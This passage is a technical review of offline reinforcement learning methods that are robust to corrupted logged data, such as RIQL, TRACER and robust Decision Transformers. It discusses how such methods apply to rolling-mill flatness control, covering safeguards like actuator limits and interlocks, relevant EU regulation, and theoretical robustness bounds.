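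RIQL's third change is to the ensemble of Q-functions. Standard IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, which gives corrupted records less weight in the imitation step. But repeatedly taking the minimum drives the learned values down without limit when next states are noisy, which causes the instability mentioned earlier. RIQL usually trains five Q-functions and takes a low *quantile*, a value near the bottom of the ranking. If the estimates are −380, −395, −400, −410 and −460, the 0.25 quantile is −410, whereas the minimum is −460. In the researchers' measurements, this method lowered the estimates for corrupted records more than those for clean ones, but it does not correct for errors that all the Q-functions share.

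These changes raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0. The gains were largest when the next states were noisy, and in that case the Walker2d score rose from 17.7 to 78.2. The Huber loss contributed most when all four elements were noisy. Training took only about 6% longer than with IQL.

The researchers also used a second collection of data, half of it from an expert. When this data was corrupted, imitation averaged 69, IQL 82 and RIQL 95. On Walker2d with noisy states, however, imitation scored 106, slightly above RIQL's 101. A mill's log probably resembles this collection more than the first, because a working controller produced it, so a mill would lose less performance by relying on imitation than the first collection's results suggest.

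### What the theorem bounds

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much corruption can cost. The theorem covers IQL without the three changes. It compares a policy trained on corrupted data with one trained on clean data:

loss in value ≤ imitation error + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √(Mζ/N)

R is the largest possible size of a reward, and N is the number of records. M describes coverage and is large if the records rarely contain the states and actions that the policy needs. The total corruption, ζ, is the sum of two quantities over all records. The first is twice the largest error that a record's false reward or next state can cause in the Q-function's target. The second is the logarithm of a factor by which corruption changes how often actions appear in the record's state.

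The imitation error usually shrinks as the data set grows. The corruption term shrinks too if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of records, for example if a mill logged corrupted data for one week and then accurate data for years. If a constant share of records is wrong, ζ/N stays the same, so more data doesn't reduce the term.

The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and perfect coverage (M = 1), the corruption term is 20,000 × √(ζ/N). But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the values of two policies can't differ by more than 200, so the theorem is useful only if ζ/N is below 0.0001. In an hour of rolling, with 72,000 transitions, four rewards that are wrong by 1 would exceed that threshold.

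The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the best value function, which false rewards and next states make hard to find. In the experiments, noisy states were the hardest case for RIQL, although false states and actions enter the formula only through a logarithm and so should matter relatively little.

### Why wrong states and mixed errors are hard

RIQL averaged about 71 with noisy rewards, 73 with noisy actions and 58 with noisy next states, but only 39 with noisy states. Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute the low score for noisy states to extra distribution shift, because the policy trains on states that never occurred and then has to act in real ones.

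A false reward or next state changes the Q-function's training target, and the Huber loss can easily discount a target that is extreme. A false state instead pairs an unchanged target with the wrong situation. Suppose an edge is 2 I-units too long and the old controller makes a suitable small adjustment, but the log stores the reading as 6. The reward and next state look ordinary, so the Huber loss does not discount the record, and the policy learns that a small adjustment is the right response to an error of 6 I-units.

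Over many records, this weakens the learned response, as storage errors do in plain imitation. The benchmark's noise makes up about 9% of the variance in the recorded states, which would weaken a straight-line response by only about 9%. The walking robot's score drops by much more, probably because its response is far from a straight line and an error in timing or balance can make the robot fall.

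Mixed corruption is hard to handle because it can leave few records entirely correct. If each of the four elements is wrong in 30% of the records, independently of the others, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the records have no errors. This is a problem for methods that depend on most records being correct. The matching errors from a faulty flatness roll would leave more records intact but make the corrupted ones harder to recognise.

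### Weighting records by uncertainty

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe TRACER, a Bayesian method for such mixtures, in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. TRACER learns a distribution of possible values for each action instead of a single number. It also learns to predict each record's state, action and reward from that distribution and the record's other elements, so it can use the relationships between them.

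TRACER then measures the distribution's spread by its *entropy* and gives each record a weight of 1/exp(entropy) in this part of the training. For a distribution that is flat over a range, exp(entropy) equals the width of that range. If we ignore a rescaling step, a record whose distribution is spread evenly over a range of 40 gets a quarter of the weight of one spread over a range of 10.

To test whether entropy identifies bad records, the researchers labelled the corrupted ones but kept the labels from the learner. They drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and compared the average entropy of the two groups. As training went on, the corrupted group had the higher average in a growing share of batches, though that share fluctuated widely. Comparing group averages doesn't show that TRACER can recognise an individual bad record. A constant offset would produce a narrow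 distribution around the wrong value, and therefore low entropy. A rare but real event could also have high entropy and be given less weight in training.

On single types of random error, TRACER averaged 61.1, barely above RIQL's 60.0. It did worse than RIQL with noisy rewards on HalfCheetah, and with noisy next states on Walker2d and Hopper. Its advantage was clearer when all four elements were corrupted, though all the methods did badly. TRACER averaged 24.5 over random and deliberately harmful errors, compared with 20.3 for RIQL and 16.0 for plain imitation.

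### Learning from sequences

Another way to cope with a false reading is to look at the readings before it. The *Decision Transformer* treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, using the same kind of network as language models. It takes a series of recent states and actions, each with the total reward still to come in that run, and outputs the next action. In operation, the user sets the desired total to a high value. Like plain imitation, the method has no Q-function that could carry errors back to earlier states.

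*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences of 20 steps. On a mill with a 50-millisecond cycle, each sequence would cover one second of rolling, so a reading that jumped for a single cycle would affect only one of the 20 steps.

The table gives scores with random noise in 30% of the states. Yang, Zhong and colleagues obtained all the scores except TRACER's, which Yang, Wang and colleagues obtained on the same benchmark. The averages are calculated from the three scores.

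| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MSG | −0.2 | −0.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| SQL | 4.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Plain imitation | 33.4 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CQL | 9.0 | 19.4 | 42.8 | 23.7 |
| IQL | 21.4 | 27.2 | 52.0 | 33.5 |
| RIQL | 27.3 | 28.4 | 62.4 | 39.4 |
| TRACER | 34.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.7 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 51.1 |

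The Decision Transformer has the highest average, although nobody had adapted it to corrupted data. Its test was slightly harder, because each state in a stored sequence is also the next state of the previous step, so one false value affects both steps. It failed when the actions were noisy, averaging about 21, compared with 73 for RIQL. That weakness may matter less on a mill, where errors at the flatness roll leave the recorded action correct, but misaligned clocks or compressed actuator data would still corrupt the recorded actions.

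Xu, Yang and colleagues added three techniques to make a Robust Decision Transformer:

- *Embedding dropout* randomly blanks out some of the numbers that the network computes from each state, action and reward total, typically 10% to 30% of them. The network then can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Blanking out raw readings instead lost too much information.
- *Gaussian weighting* reduces the influence of actions and rewards that the network predicts badly. The weight is exp(−β × error²), so with β = 1 a prediction error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02.
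- *Iterative data correction* replaces an action or reward in the data set with the network's own prediction if the prediction error is far above average.

In tests of the separate parts, Gaussian weighting seemed to help most. But it could keep a mill's policy from learning an operator's unusual but correct response to a rare defect, because the network would predict that action badly. Data correction might overwrite the action, and it would also remove some of the variation that a learner needs to estimate the actuators' strength.

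The correction step does not correct states, because the researchers considered them too complex to predict reliably and left that problem for future work. This may be why the three techniques raised the average score by 46% with noisy actions but by only 17% with noisy states. *ADG* (2025) tries to repair the data set before training. According to the paper, its *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise, can distinguish corrupted samples from clean ones. In most cases, ordinary algorithms trained with *ADG* outperformed the versions designed for corrupted data.

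The Robust Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage on small data sets. Xu, Yang and colleagues kept only 10% of the recorded runs for the three robots and 1% for a simulated robot hand, and added tasks in a simulated kitchen. Across all tasks and types of random error, their method averaged 57.8, compared with 45.1 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. RIQL averaged 29.3, slightly below plain imitation at 31.1. RIQL improved considerably when its policy used the same type of network as the Robust Decision Transformer, but it still scored lower.

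A mill produces plenty of data, but Ringwood's mill divides its production among about 3,000 rolling schedules. Two 3 km coils yield about 12,000 transitions, roughly as many as the reduced robot data sets contain. For rarely used schedules, the results on those reduced sets are therefore probably more relevant than RIQL's high scores on the full sets.

The Robust Decision Transformer also remained stable when the researchers added noise to the readings during operation, while RIQL and the ordinary version lost much of their performance. Neither version solves the problem of masked sensors, which make some stretches of rolling look better than they were. A user who asks for a high total may get the actions taken in those stretches.

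### Smoother value functions and causal features

Two methods from 2025 focus on the hard cases. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suspect that corrupted data lead training to fragile solutions, where a small change in the network's parameters causes a large error. At each training step, their method first shifts the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the error most. It then works out the best correction from there and applies it to the original parameters.

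Sharpness-aware training favours solutions that remain good when the parameters change slightly. Suppose the error at a distance x from one solution is 100x², and the error at the same distance from another is 0.5 + x². Ordinary training selects the first solution because its own error is zero. At a distance of 0.1, the errors are 1.0 and 0.51, so sharpness-aware training selects the second.

Xu and Chen applied this only to the state-value function V, because in a trial on HalfCheetah, applying it to the Q-function or the policy alone lowered performance. They tested noisy states and mixtures of noisy states, actions and rewards. With random errors, IQL's average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 and RIQL's from 34.0 to 39.5. IQL improved in all 12 tests, including those with deliberately harmful errors. RIQL got worse in four, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. On Hopper with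 harmful mixed errors, for example, its score fell from 60 to 50. Each test had only three training runs, and their results differed widely, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

The other method, described in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Through Causal Feature Disentanglement* (2025), trains a network to divide each state into causal features, which determine what happens next, and non-causal features, which are supposed to contain most of the corruption. It adds noise to the non-causal features of 20% of the states and trains the network to keep its representation unchanged. A second network learns how the variables normally depend on each other and repairs values that break the pattern.

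With noisy states, this method scored 84 on Hopper and 45 on Walker2d, compared with 66 and 53 for the Robust Decision Transformer. These scores come from shorter training than those in the table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. The paper's explanation for the weaker result on Walker2d is that walking depends on close coordination between joints, while the method assumes that each variable depends on only a few others.

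Flatness control resembles Walker2d in this respect because roll bending changes the stress in every zone, and the system subtracts the average of all zones from each one. The method also assumes that corruption mostly leaves the causal features intact, but on a mill the flatness reading is both the most important variable and the one that the roll measures incorrectly. A third assumption is that the data include every common cause of the variables, but many logs omit strip temperature, which affects readings across the whole width.

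### Choosing settings without a test robot

The published scores for all these methods depend on well-chosen settings. Yang, Zhong and colleagues used three Q-functions, a quantile of 0.25 and δ = 0.1 for Hopper with noisy states, but five Q-functions, a quantile of 0.5 and δ = 1 with noisy next states. Xu and Chen used parameter shifts from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the robot and the type of error.

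In these experiments, the researchers knew which element they had corrupted and could test policies in an accurate simulator. Mill engineers usually know neither the type nor the amount of corruption. Comparing candidate policies on the log would favor the one that best fits the false readings, so the engineers would have to choose the settings in advance. For RIQL, they could start with five Q-functions, a quantile of 0.1 and δ = 1, which gave the best or nearly the best results in the mixed-error tests of Yang, Zhong and colleagues. If most of the errors are in the next states, the researchers advise a higher quantile, such as 0.25, because the lower one makes the learned values too pessimistic.

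## Fourth view: limit what the learned controller may do

The first three approaches try to improve the policy, but none can show that it is right in every state the mill might reach. Safety engineers therefore assume that the policy is wrong somewhere and limit the damage it can do. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for chemical plants, where distribution shift could lead a learned policy to choose unsafe actions.

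### From a wrong value to a broken strip

Most errors in a flatness policy would only spoil steel. For example, a policy might learn to remove the false edge waves of about 4 I-units that Yu and colleagues calculated. It would then bend the rolls until the real edges were 4 I-units too short. At 2 N/mm² per I-unit, the edges would carry 118 N/mm² instead of 110, which is unlikely to break them. But tension hides the resulting waves, so a mill running at 10 m/s, or 36 km of strip an hour, could produce a lot of bad strip before anyone noticed.

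A dead sensor could do more harm, because its reading doesn't respond to anything the mill does. In the earlier example, the dead zone appeared about 53 I-units too long. A policy that trusted this reading would keep extra coolant on that zone indefinitely, and the roll there would shrink until the strip was too short and too tight. If the dead zone was at the edge, the policy might also tilt the rolls. Adding 0.001 mm of tilt per cycle would take the mill of Song and colleagues from level to its 0.15 mm limit in 7.5 seconds. An actuator at its limit can't move further in that direction to correct a new disturbance. If both bending systems came close to their limits, the mill could also start shifting its rolls, which wears them.

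An automatic correction can damage something it doesn't measure, even when its sensor is accurate. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Research on Broken Edge Wave Control Strategy Caused by Edge Drop Control*, studied a cold mill that automatically corrected edge drop, the thinning of the strip near its edges. The correction caused edge waves, so the researchers had to revise it and add a separate control model for the waves. A learned flatness policy could similarly disturb thickness if its reward covered only flatness.

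Flatness errors are dangerous because they make the tension across the strip uneven. Primetals Technologies says its flatness control keeps the tensile stress even to minimise the risk of strip breaks. If a policy made an edge 50 I-units too short, that edge would carry 210 N/mm², nearly twice the average, and any small crack there would concentrate the stress further. In extreme cases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, non-flat strip breaks and the mill crashes, causing lost production and equipment damage costing many thousands of dollars.

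People are most exposed when strip enters the mill. California Steel Industries (2022) describes operators on the floor who steer the front end of the strip into each set of rolls before the mill accelerates. A flatness policy does little at that stage, because the flatness roll needs strip under tension. But after a break, workers have to clear the loose steel and rethread the mill, so every break a policy causes brings them back to the machinery.

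### Limits, fallback and interlocks

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the size and speed of each actuator's movements. Mills already have a natural centre for such a limit, because a set-up model calculates starting values for the actuators. ABB lists among the goals of its model keeping these values within the limits of the material and the mill, and avoiding strip breaks. A program between the policy and the actuators could then enforce two rules:

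- |new position − starting value| ≤ m
- |new position − last position| ≤ d

Suppose one unit of bending changes the flatness by 0.5 I-units and the limit m is 4 units. To remove 4 I-units of false edge wave, the policy would need 8 units of bending. The limit stops it at 4, so the real edges end up 2 I-units too short instead of 4. A fixed limit is useful against sensor faults because it doesn't depend on measuring the true flatness.

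The limit also blocks some good corrections. If the set-up model were wrong by 6 units, the strip would start 3 I-units off, and the policy could correct only 2 of them. On a mill like Ringwood's, where the model's parameters vary widely between schedules, a margin wide enough for every coil might not restrain the policy much.

The second rule allows more time to respond to a faulty policy. With d = 0.2 units per cycle, such a policy needs a second to move 4 units. The same limit slows a good policy, so a real disturbance of 2 I-units would take a second, or 10 m of strip, to correct.

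Engineers could instead centre the limit on what the conventional controller would do, so that the limit moves with real disturbances. But the conventional controller uses the same flatness roll as the policy. In the example with the false edge waves, it would apply 8 units of bending, and the policy could add 4 more.

Another safeguard is to hand control back to the conventional controller when something looks wrong, but the strip's travel time to the flatness roll delays the switch. Suppose a faulty policy increases the flatness error by 0.5 I-units per cycle, and the mill switches controllers when the measured error reaches 5 I-units. The strip in the roll gap reaches that level after ten cycles, but the flatness roll measures it four cycles later, when the error in the gap is already 7 I-units. A lower threshold would trigger the switch sooner but would also interrupt normal rolling,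 since even the adaptive controller of Song and colleagues allowed errors of up to 5 I-units.

The conventional controller should also start from the present actuator positions. Its predictor needs the policy's last four adjustments, whose effects have not yet reached the roll.

Switching to the conventional controller does not help when the flatness roll is faulty, because that controller would respond to the same false reading. The mill then needs a fallback that does not use the roll's readings. Primetals Technologies describes a part of its system that adjusts for changes in rolling force before they affect the strip. A mill could use such a function alone for a while, with the other actuators held still. The function could not correct for slow changes, such as the rolls swelling with heat, so an operator would soon have to take over or stop the mill.

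The final safeguard is an *interlock*, a separate device that stops the machine or blocks a movement when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It should have its own sensor and processor so that the policy cannot override it. On a rolling mill, an interlock might stop the rolls when a sudden drop in tension indicates that the strip has broken. If the rolls take three seconds to stop from 10 m/s at a steady rate, another 15 m of strip passes through them. Detecting the break half a second sooner would keep 5 m of strip from passing through.

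However, an interlock on tension can't prevent the break. One edge of the strip can be at 210 N/mm² while the average is still 110, so the total tension looks normal until the strip tears. Limits on the actuators do more to protect the strip than interlocks, which protect people and equipment from the consequences of a bad policy.

### Correcting actions with a learned cost model

Fixed limits treat every state alike. Durkin and colleagues, several of whom work for Shell, propose a program that adjusts the policy's actions according to the current state. They first train a neural network on the plant's records to predict a cost from the state and the action. The cost is the sum of the distances from two targets, one for temperature and one for the concentration of the product. While the plant runs, the program repeats these steps in every control period:

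1. It reads the state, and the policy proposes an action a.
2. The network calculates how the predicted cost would change if each part of the action changed slightly.
3. The program moves the action a short way in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.
4. If necessary, it brings the result back within the allowed range, and then applies it.

In symbols, the third step is:

corrected action = a − η × (slope of the predicted cost at a)

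where η sets the size of the step. An ordinary network could have several dips in its predicted cost, and moving downhill might lead into the wrong one. Durkin and colleagues therefore use an *input-convex* network, whose predicted cost is shaped like a bowl for any given state. Each layer combines the outputs of the previous layer using only weights that are zero or positive, and passes the result through a function that curves upwards and never decreases. Adding bowls together gives another bowl, so the final output keeps the shape. The state enters by a separate route without these restrictions.

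For example, suppose the predicted cost is (a − 0.1)² and the policy proposes 0.7. The slope there is 1.2, so with η = 0.25 the corrected action is 0.4. A second version of the method divides the slope by the curvature, which is 2 here, and goes straight to the lowest point at 0.1. In the first version, η must be chosen carefully even though the cost is bowl-shaped. With η = 1.25, the action would jump to −0.8, where the predicted cost is 0.81, more than twice its starting value. Durkin and colleagues also found that large steps could cause overshoots and instability.

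The researchers tested the method on a simulated one-cubic-metre reactor that makes a polymer through a reaction that releases heat. Every half hour, the policy changes the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction and the temperature of the coolant. If the reactor reaches about 365 K (92 °C), the reaction can run away. The three tasks were starting up, switching to a grade of polymer made at a higher temperature, and switching back. For each task, the researchers recorded 100 runs of 100 hours under conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. They then trained an imitation policy and an IQL policy on these records.

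In the table, 0 is the score of the worst recorded run for each task and 100 that of the best.

| Task | Conventional controllers in the records | Imitation | Imitation with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| To the hotter grade | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Back to the cooler grade | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
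| Average | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved a weak policy but hardly changed the average score of a strong one. During start-up, it slightly lowered IQL's average score but raised its worst score, which matters more for safety, from 72.7 to 81.1.

These scores measure how well the controllers reached their targets. They are only indirect evidence of safety, since the cost model contains no hard limit on temperature and Durkin and colleagues don't prove that the corrected policy is stable. They report that the corrected imitation policy stayed within safe limits in every run back to the cooler grade. But they say the risk of a runaway reaction lies mainly in the other two tasks, where the temperature is harder to hold or has to rise.

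The cost model also predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary network, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47, but it gave steadier control on the one task where the researchers compared the two. The networks' outputs often conflicted on whether the coolant should be warmer or cooler. A good fit to the records is therefore weak evidence that a network's corrections are safe.

Because of the travel delay, a rolling mill would need a different cost function, one that covers flatness readings at least four cycles ahead. Durkin and colleagues leave cost functions that span several steps to future work.

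### When the safeguard shares the fault

In this method, the policy and the cost model read the same state and learn from the same records. The tests included random measurement noise, but no sensors that had failed or had a constant offset. A safeguard that depends on the same data as the policy gives much less protection than an equally accurate one whose errors are independent of the policy's. If the policy and the safeguard are each wrong in 1% of cycles and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cycles. If half of each one's errors come from the same faulty flatness roll, both are wrong in about 0.5% of cycles, or about 50 times as often.

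A safeguard that uses the same faulty sensor data can even make a good policy perform worse. Suppose a measuring roll reads 3 I-units too high and the operators allow for it. A policy that imitated them would keep the strip flat. But a cost model based on the reading would count the 3 I-units as a flatness error, and each correction would push the strip away from flat.

Storage errors could have a worse effect. In the earlier example of altered archive readings, the log made an actuator with a strength of 0.5 appear to have one of −0.3. A cost model that learned this would lower its predicted cost by moving the actuator the wrong way. Pure imitation of the same log would only correct errors too weakly, so the added safeguard would turn a mild fault into a serious one. The bowl shape would not prevent this, because the bottom of the bowl would be in the wrong place. That example was extreme,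 but it shows why a cost model needs its own test on the mill, such as small deliberate actuator movements.

The correction is still useful against errors that come only from the policy. On one reactor task, imitation scored 4.7 because it copied sluggish controllers, and the same records contained enough information for the cost model to improve on them. For faults in the sensor or the log, a mill needs a safeguard based on other evidence: a limit around the set-up model's values, an interlock with its own sensor, or a cost model trained on separately measured strip.

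### Learned control at the Fadhili gas plant

At least one large plant has adopted reinforcement learning with several of these safeguards. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that it had installed several learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. They control a unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse.

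Yokogawa says it built a simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and evaluated their reliability. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the unit's core process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, which retells the announcement, adds that the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact.

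Yokogawa reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators had to intervene much less often. These are the company's own early figures, from a system still under evaluation. The announcement omits the period they cover, how Yokogawa calculated the savings, and how often the safety functions acted.

The project supports introducing a learned controller in stages, but it doesn't test learning from faulty records, because the controllers learned in a simulator. Engineer Live says the algorithm needs no predefined model, yet it also describes the detailed simulator used for training. Neither account mentions a test with a failed or biased sensor. A gas-treatment unit probably also changes more slowly than a rolling mill, which gives operators more time to step in.

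### Standards and law

Engineers design interlocks to functional-safety standards. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how rarely they may fail, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. For a function that has to act only occasionally, level 2 allows at most one failure in 100 demands on average, and level 3 one in 1,000. To support those figures with 95% confidence by testing alone, a mill would need about 300 realistic demands in a row without a failure for level 2, and about 3,000 for level 3. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a tension switch from the known reliability of its parts. They have no comparable method for a neural network, which is a good reason to keep the learned policy out of the interlock.

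In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. Some sources still give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction, according to IBF Solutions. There is no transition period. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that machines sold up to 19 January fall under the directive and those sold later fall under the regulation. Industry representatives have asked for a postponement because many technical standards are not ready.

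Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) sets out what the Regulation requires of learned systems. An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and any machine that contains one. Such a machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes, which is the principle behind the limits described above. The Regulation also requires makers to protect safety-related data and signals from accidental or deliberate corruption. A manufacturer might argue that the rules on evolving behaviour don't cover a policy that is trained on old records and then left unchanged while the mill runs.

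The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but a 2026 amending law changed how it treats machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this law appeared on 24 July. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI built into products to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from the direct scope of most of them. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. These should include the AI Act's quality criteria for training data, which would be directly relevant to a safety function trained on faulty records.

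Critics and supporters disagree about the interval before then. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the interval leaves learned safety components in machinery without binding AI-specific rules, since standards can't replace legal duties. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the law moves the protection rather than dropping it, and manufacturers can meanwhile use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. There is a gap, but it is partial, because independent assessment of evolving safety components begins in January 2027, while detailed duties on matters such as training data may not apply until about 18 months later.

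Most of these rules probably would not apply to an ordinary flatness policy. Under the amended AI Act, AI used solely for performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer whose interlocks work independently of the policy could argue that a bad adjustment spoils strip but doesn't endanger anyone. Without such interlocks, a policy that could break the strip near workers would be much harder to classify as quality control.

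## Whether robustness can be guaranteed when the share of bad data is unknown

Limits and interlocks contain the damage from a bad policy. A theorem about the learning method could rule out some of that damage in advance by bounding the performance lost to a given amount of false data. Several such theorems exist for offline learning, but most require the amount of false data as an input, which mill engineers rarely know.

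### Two measures of corruption

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure corruption by the share ε of false records, regardless of the size of each error. They assume an adversary who inspects a clean log of N transitions and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary data.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures corruption by the total error across all records rather than the share of records that are bad. The error in each record is the amount by which corruption shifts the sum of the expected reward and the value of the next state. The total is called the cumulative corruption, ζ.

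The same fault can be large when measured by the share of false records, ε, but small when measured by the total error in the rewards. Suppose one zone of a 31-zone roll always reads 3 I-units too long. Every record is then false, so ε is 100% and a guarantee based on it is worthless. But on flat strip, the fault adds only about 0.19 I-units to the average flatness error. If the rewards cover a range of 50 I-units, the total error over an hour of rolling equals that of about 270 completely wrong rewards out of 72,000. ε is better suited to brief, severe faults such as glitches.

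In Zhang and colleagues' model, an adversary alters the log after collection, as a storage error would. In Ye and colleagues' model, corruption happens during collection and affects what the old controller does next, which is closer to an error at the roll. The match isn't exact, because in their model the process itself continues from the altered state, whereas a false reading leaves the strip unchanged until the controller reacts.

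### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. They assume that the average reward and the chances of each next state depend linearly on d known features of the state and action. Their method works backwards from the last step:

1. It divides the records at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For each record in a step's group, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state, which is zero after the last step.
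3. It fits a linear function to these totals by *robust regression*, which stays accurate when some of the points are false.
4. If the log doesn't cover every kind of state and action, it subtracts a margin for uncertainty.
5. It chooses the action with the highest result and moves back one step.

No method can guarantee a loss smaller than roughly dHε, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of false records, because an adversary can concentrate the false records on the states and actions that appear least often in the log. With 100 equally common combinations of state and action, falsifying 1% of the records could corrupt every record of one combination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible once d reaches 1/ε. For a linear model with 40 features, one for each of 31 zones and nine for the actuators and speed, that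 happens when 2.5% of the records are false.

Although mill faults aren't targeted, a sensor might happen to fail while the mill is rolling a rare grade. The worst case also doesn't apply to every task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) finds that some linear problems are intrinsically robust to altered rewards.

The best guarantee requires *full coverage*, which means that the log contains variation in every direction of the feature space. If ξ measures the variation in the weakest direction, no margin is necessary, and the loss is at most a term that shrinks with more data plus a constant times:

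(σ + H)H²ε/ξ

where σ is the noise in the rewards. More data can't reduce this second term. The method doesn't need to know ε as long as the robust regression doesn't, and that is a realistic condition. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to convert estimators that need a tight limit on the false share into ones that are essentially as accurate without it.

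However, the guarantee is too loose for a mill. With 40 features, ξ is at most 1/40. Over 100 steps, or five seconds of rolling, the term is then smaller than the largest possible total reward only if fewer than one record in 400,000 is false, or about one in five and a half hours of rolling, even ignoring noise and constants.

Without full coverage, the method needs the margin, because a few false records can make a rarely tried action look excellent. When each combination of state and action has its own estimate, the margin is roughly:

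H√(ε/ν)

where ν is the combination's share of the log. With 1% false records, a combination that makes up a quarter of the log loses 0.2H. One that makes up 1% of the log loses H, the whole range of possible values. The program can't calculate these margins without ε or a tight upper limit on it.

The bound on the loss then grows with the square root of ε, the share of false records, rather than with ε itself, so cutting that share to a quarter only halves the bound. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better margin could remove the square root. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) has the same square root in its bound and attributes it to the weaker coverage.

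### Why the learner needs a limit on the false share

Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no offline method can do well on both clean and corrupted logs unless it knows which kind it has. Their proof uses two situations that produce the same log. Here is a version with 10,000 records of two bending settings, where the reward is 1 if the strip is within tolerance and 0 if not:

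| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 500 | 9,500 |
| Within tolerance, according to the log | 70% | 50% |
| True rate if the log is clean | 70% | 50% |
| True rate if 200 records of A are false | 30% | 50% |

A learner that finds the best setting from any large clean log has to choose A, and would lose 20 percentage points if 200 records were false. A learner that always chose B would lose 20 points if the log were clean. If A had only 200 records and all were false, choosing it could lose 50 points.

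A learner given the limit that up to 2% of the log may be false can calculate how far to distrust each average, even though it can't determine which situation is real. The true rate could be as low as 30% for A but no lower than about 48% for B, so a cautious learner picks B. Engineers who don't know the limit could assume 2%, and the guarantee would hold if the false share was no higher than that. The theorem therefore rules out a method that adjusts its caution automatically, but it still allows one that is always cautious and sometimes misses a real improvement.

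A learner that can run trials can also reduce the effect of false records by trying setting A more often. If A made up half the records and 2% of all records were false, they could shift A's average by only 4 points. A mill could get the same benefit from a supervised trial of A.

Research on confidence intervals probably explains why the margin is the hard part. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner chooses the action whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. Robust estimates can be made without knowing ε, but according to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), a valid interval for the average of normally distributed data has to be exponentially wider when ε is unknown. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) describes a similar gap in regression, where methods that adapt to an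 unknown share give good estimates but no guaranteed intervals. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) extends the problem to estimates of many quantities at once.

The model closest to a faulty sensor is in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026). In it, an unknown share of the readings have an offset, and all the readings have the same level of random noise. If that level is also unknown, the confidence interval can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), where n is the number of readings. At that rate, halving the interval takes 256 times as many readings, instead of the usual four.

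### Giving less weight to unusual records

Ye and colleagues limit the influence of records that have few others like them, because a false record does most harm where little other evidence contradicts it. When they fit the values, they divide each record's squared error by:

σ² = the larger of 1 and (uncertainty / α)

Here σ² is a weighting factor, not the noise in the rewards, and α is a tuning parameter. The uncertainty measures how far two possible value functions could differ on this record while nearly agreeing on the rest of the log. For a setting with m similar records, the uncertainty starts at about 1/√m.

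With α = 0.1, a setting with 400 records has an uncertainty of 0.05, so its records keep their full weight. A setting with four records has an uncertainty of 0.5, so σ² is 5 and each record gets a fifth of its original weight. Because these records now count for less, the uncertainty rises, and the program repeats the calculation until no σ² more than doubles in one round. In this example it stops after three rounds, when σ² is about 17 and each of the four records has about a seventeenth of its original weight.

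This procedure does not check whether a record is false, so it reduces the weight of an accurate record of a rare defect as much as that of a false one. The program also subtracts a larger margin from the value of a rarely used setting.

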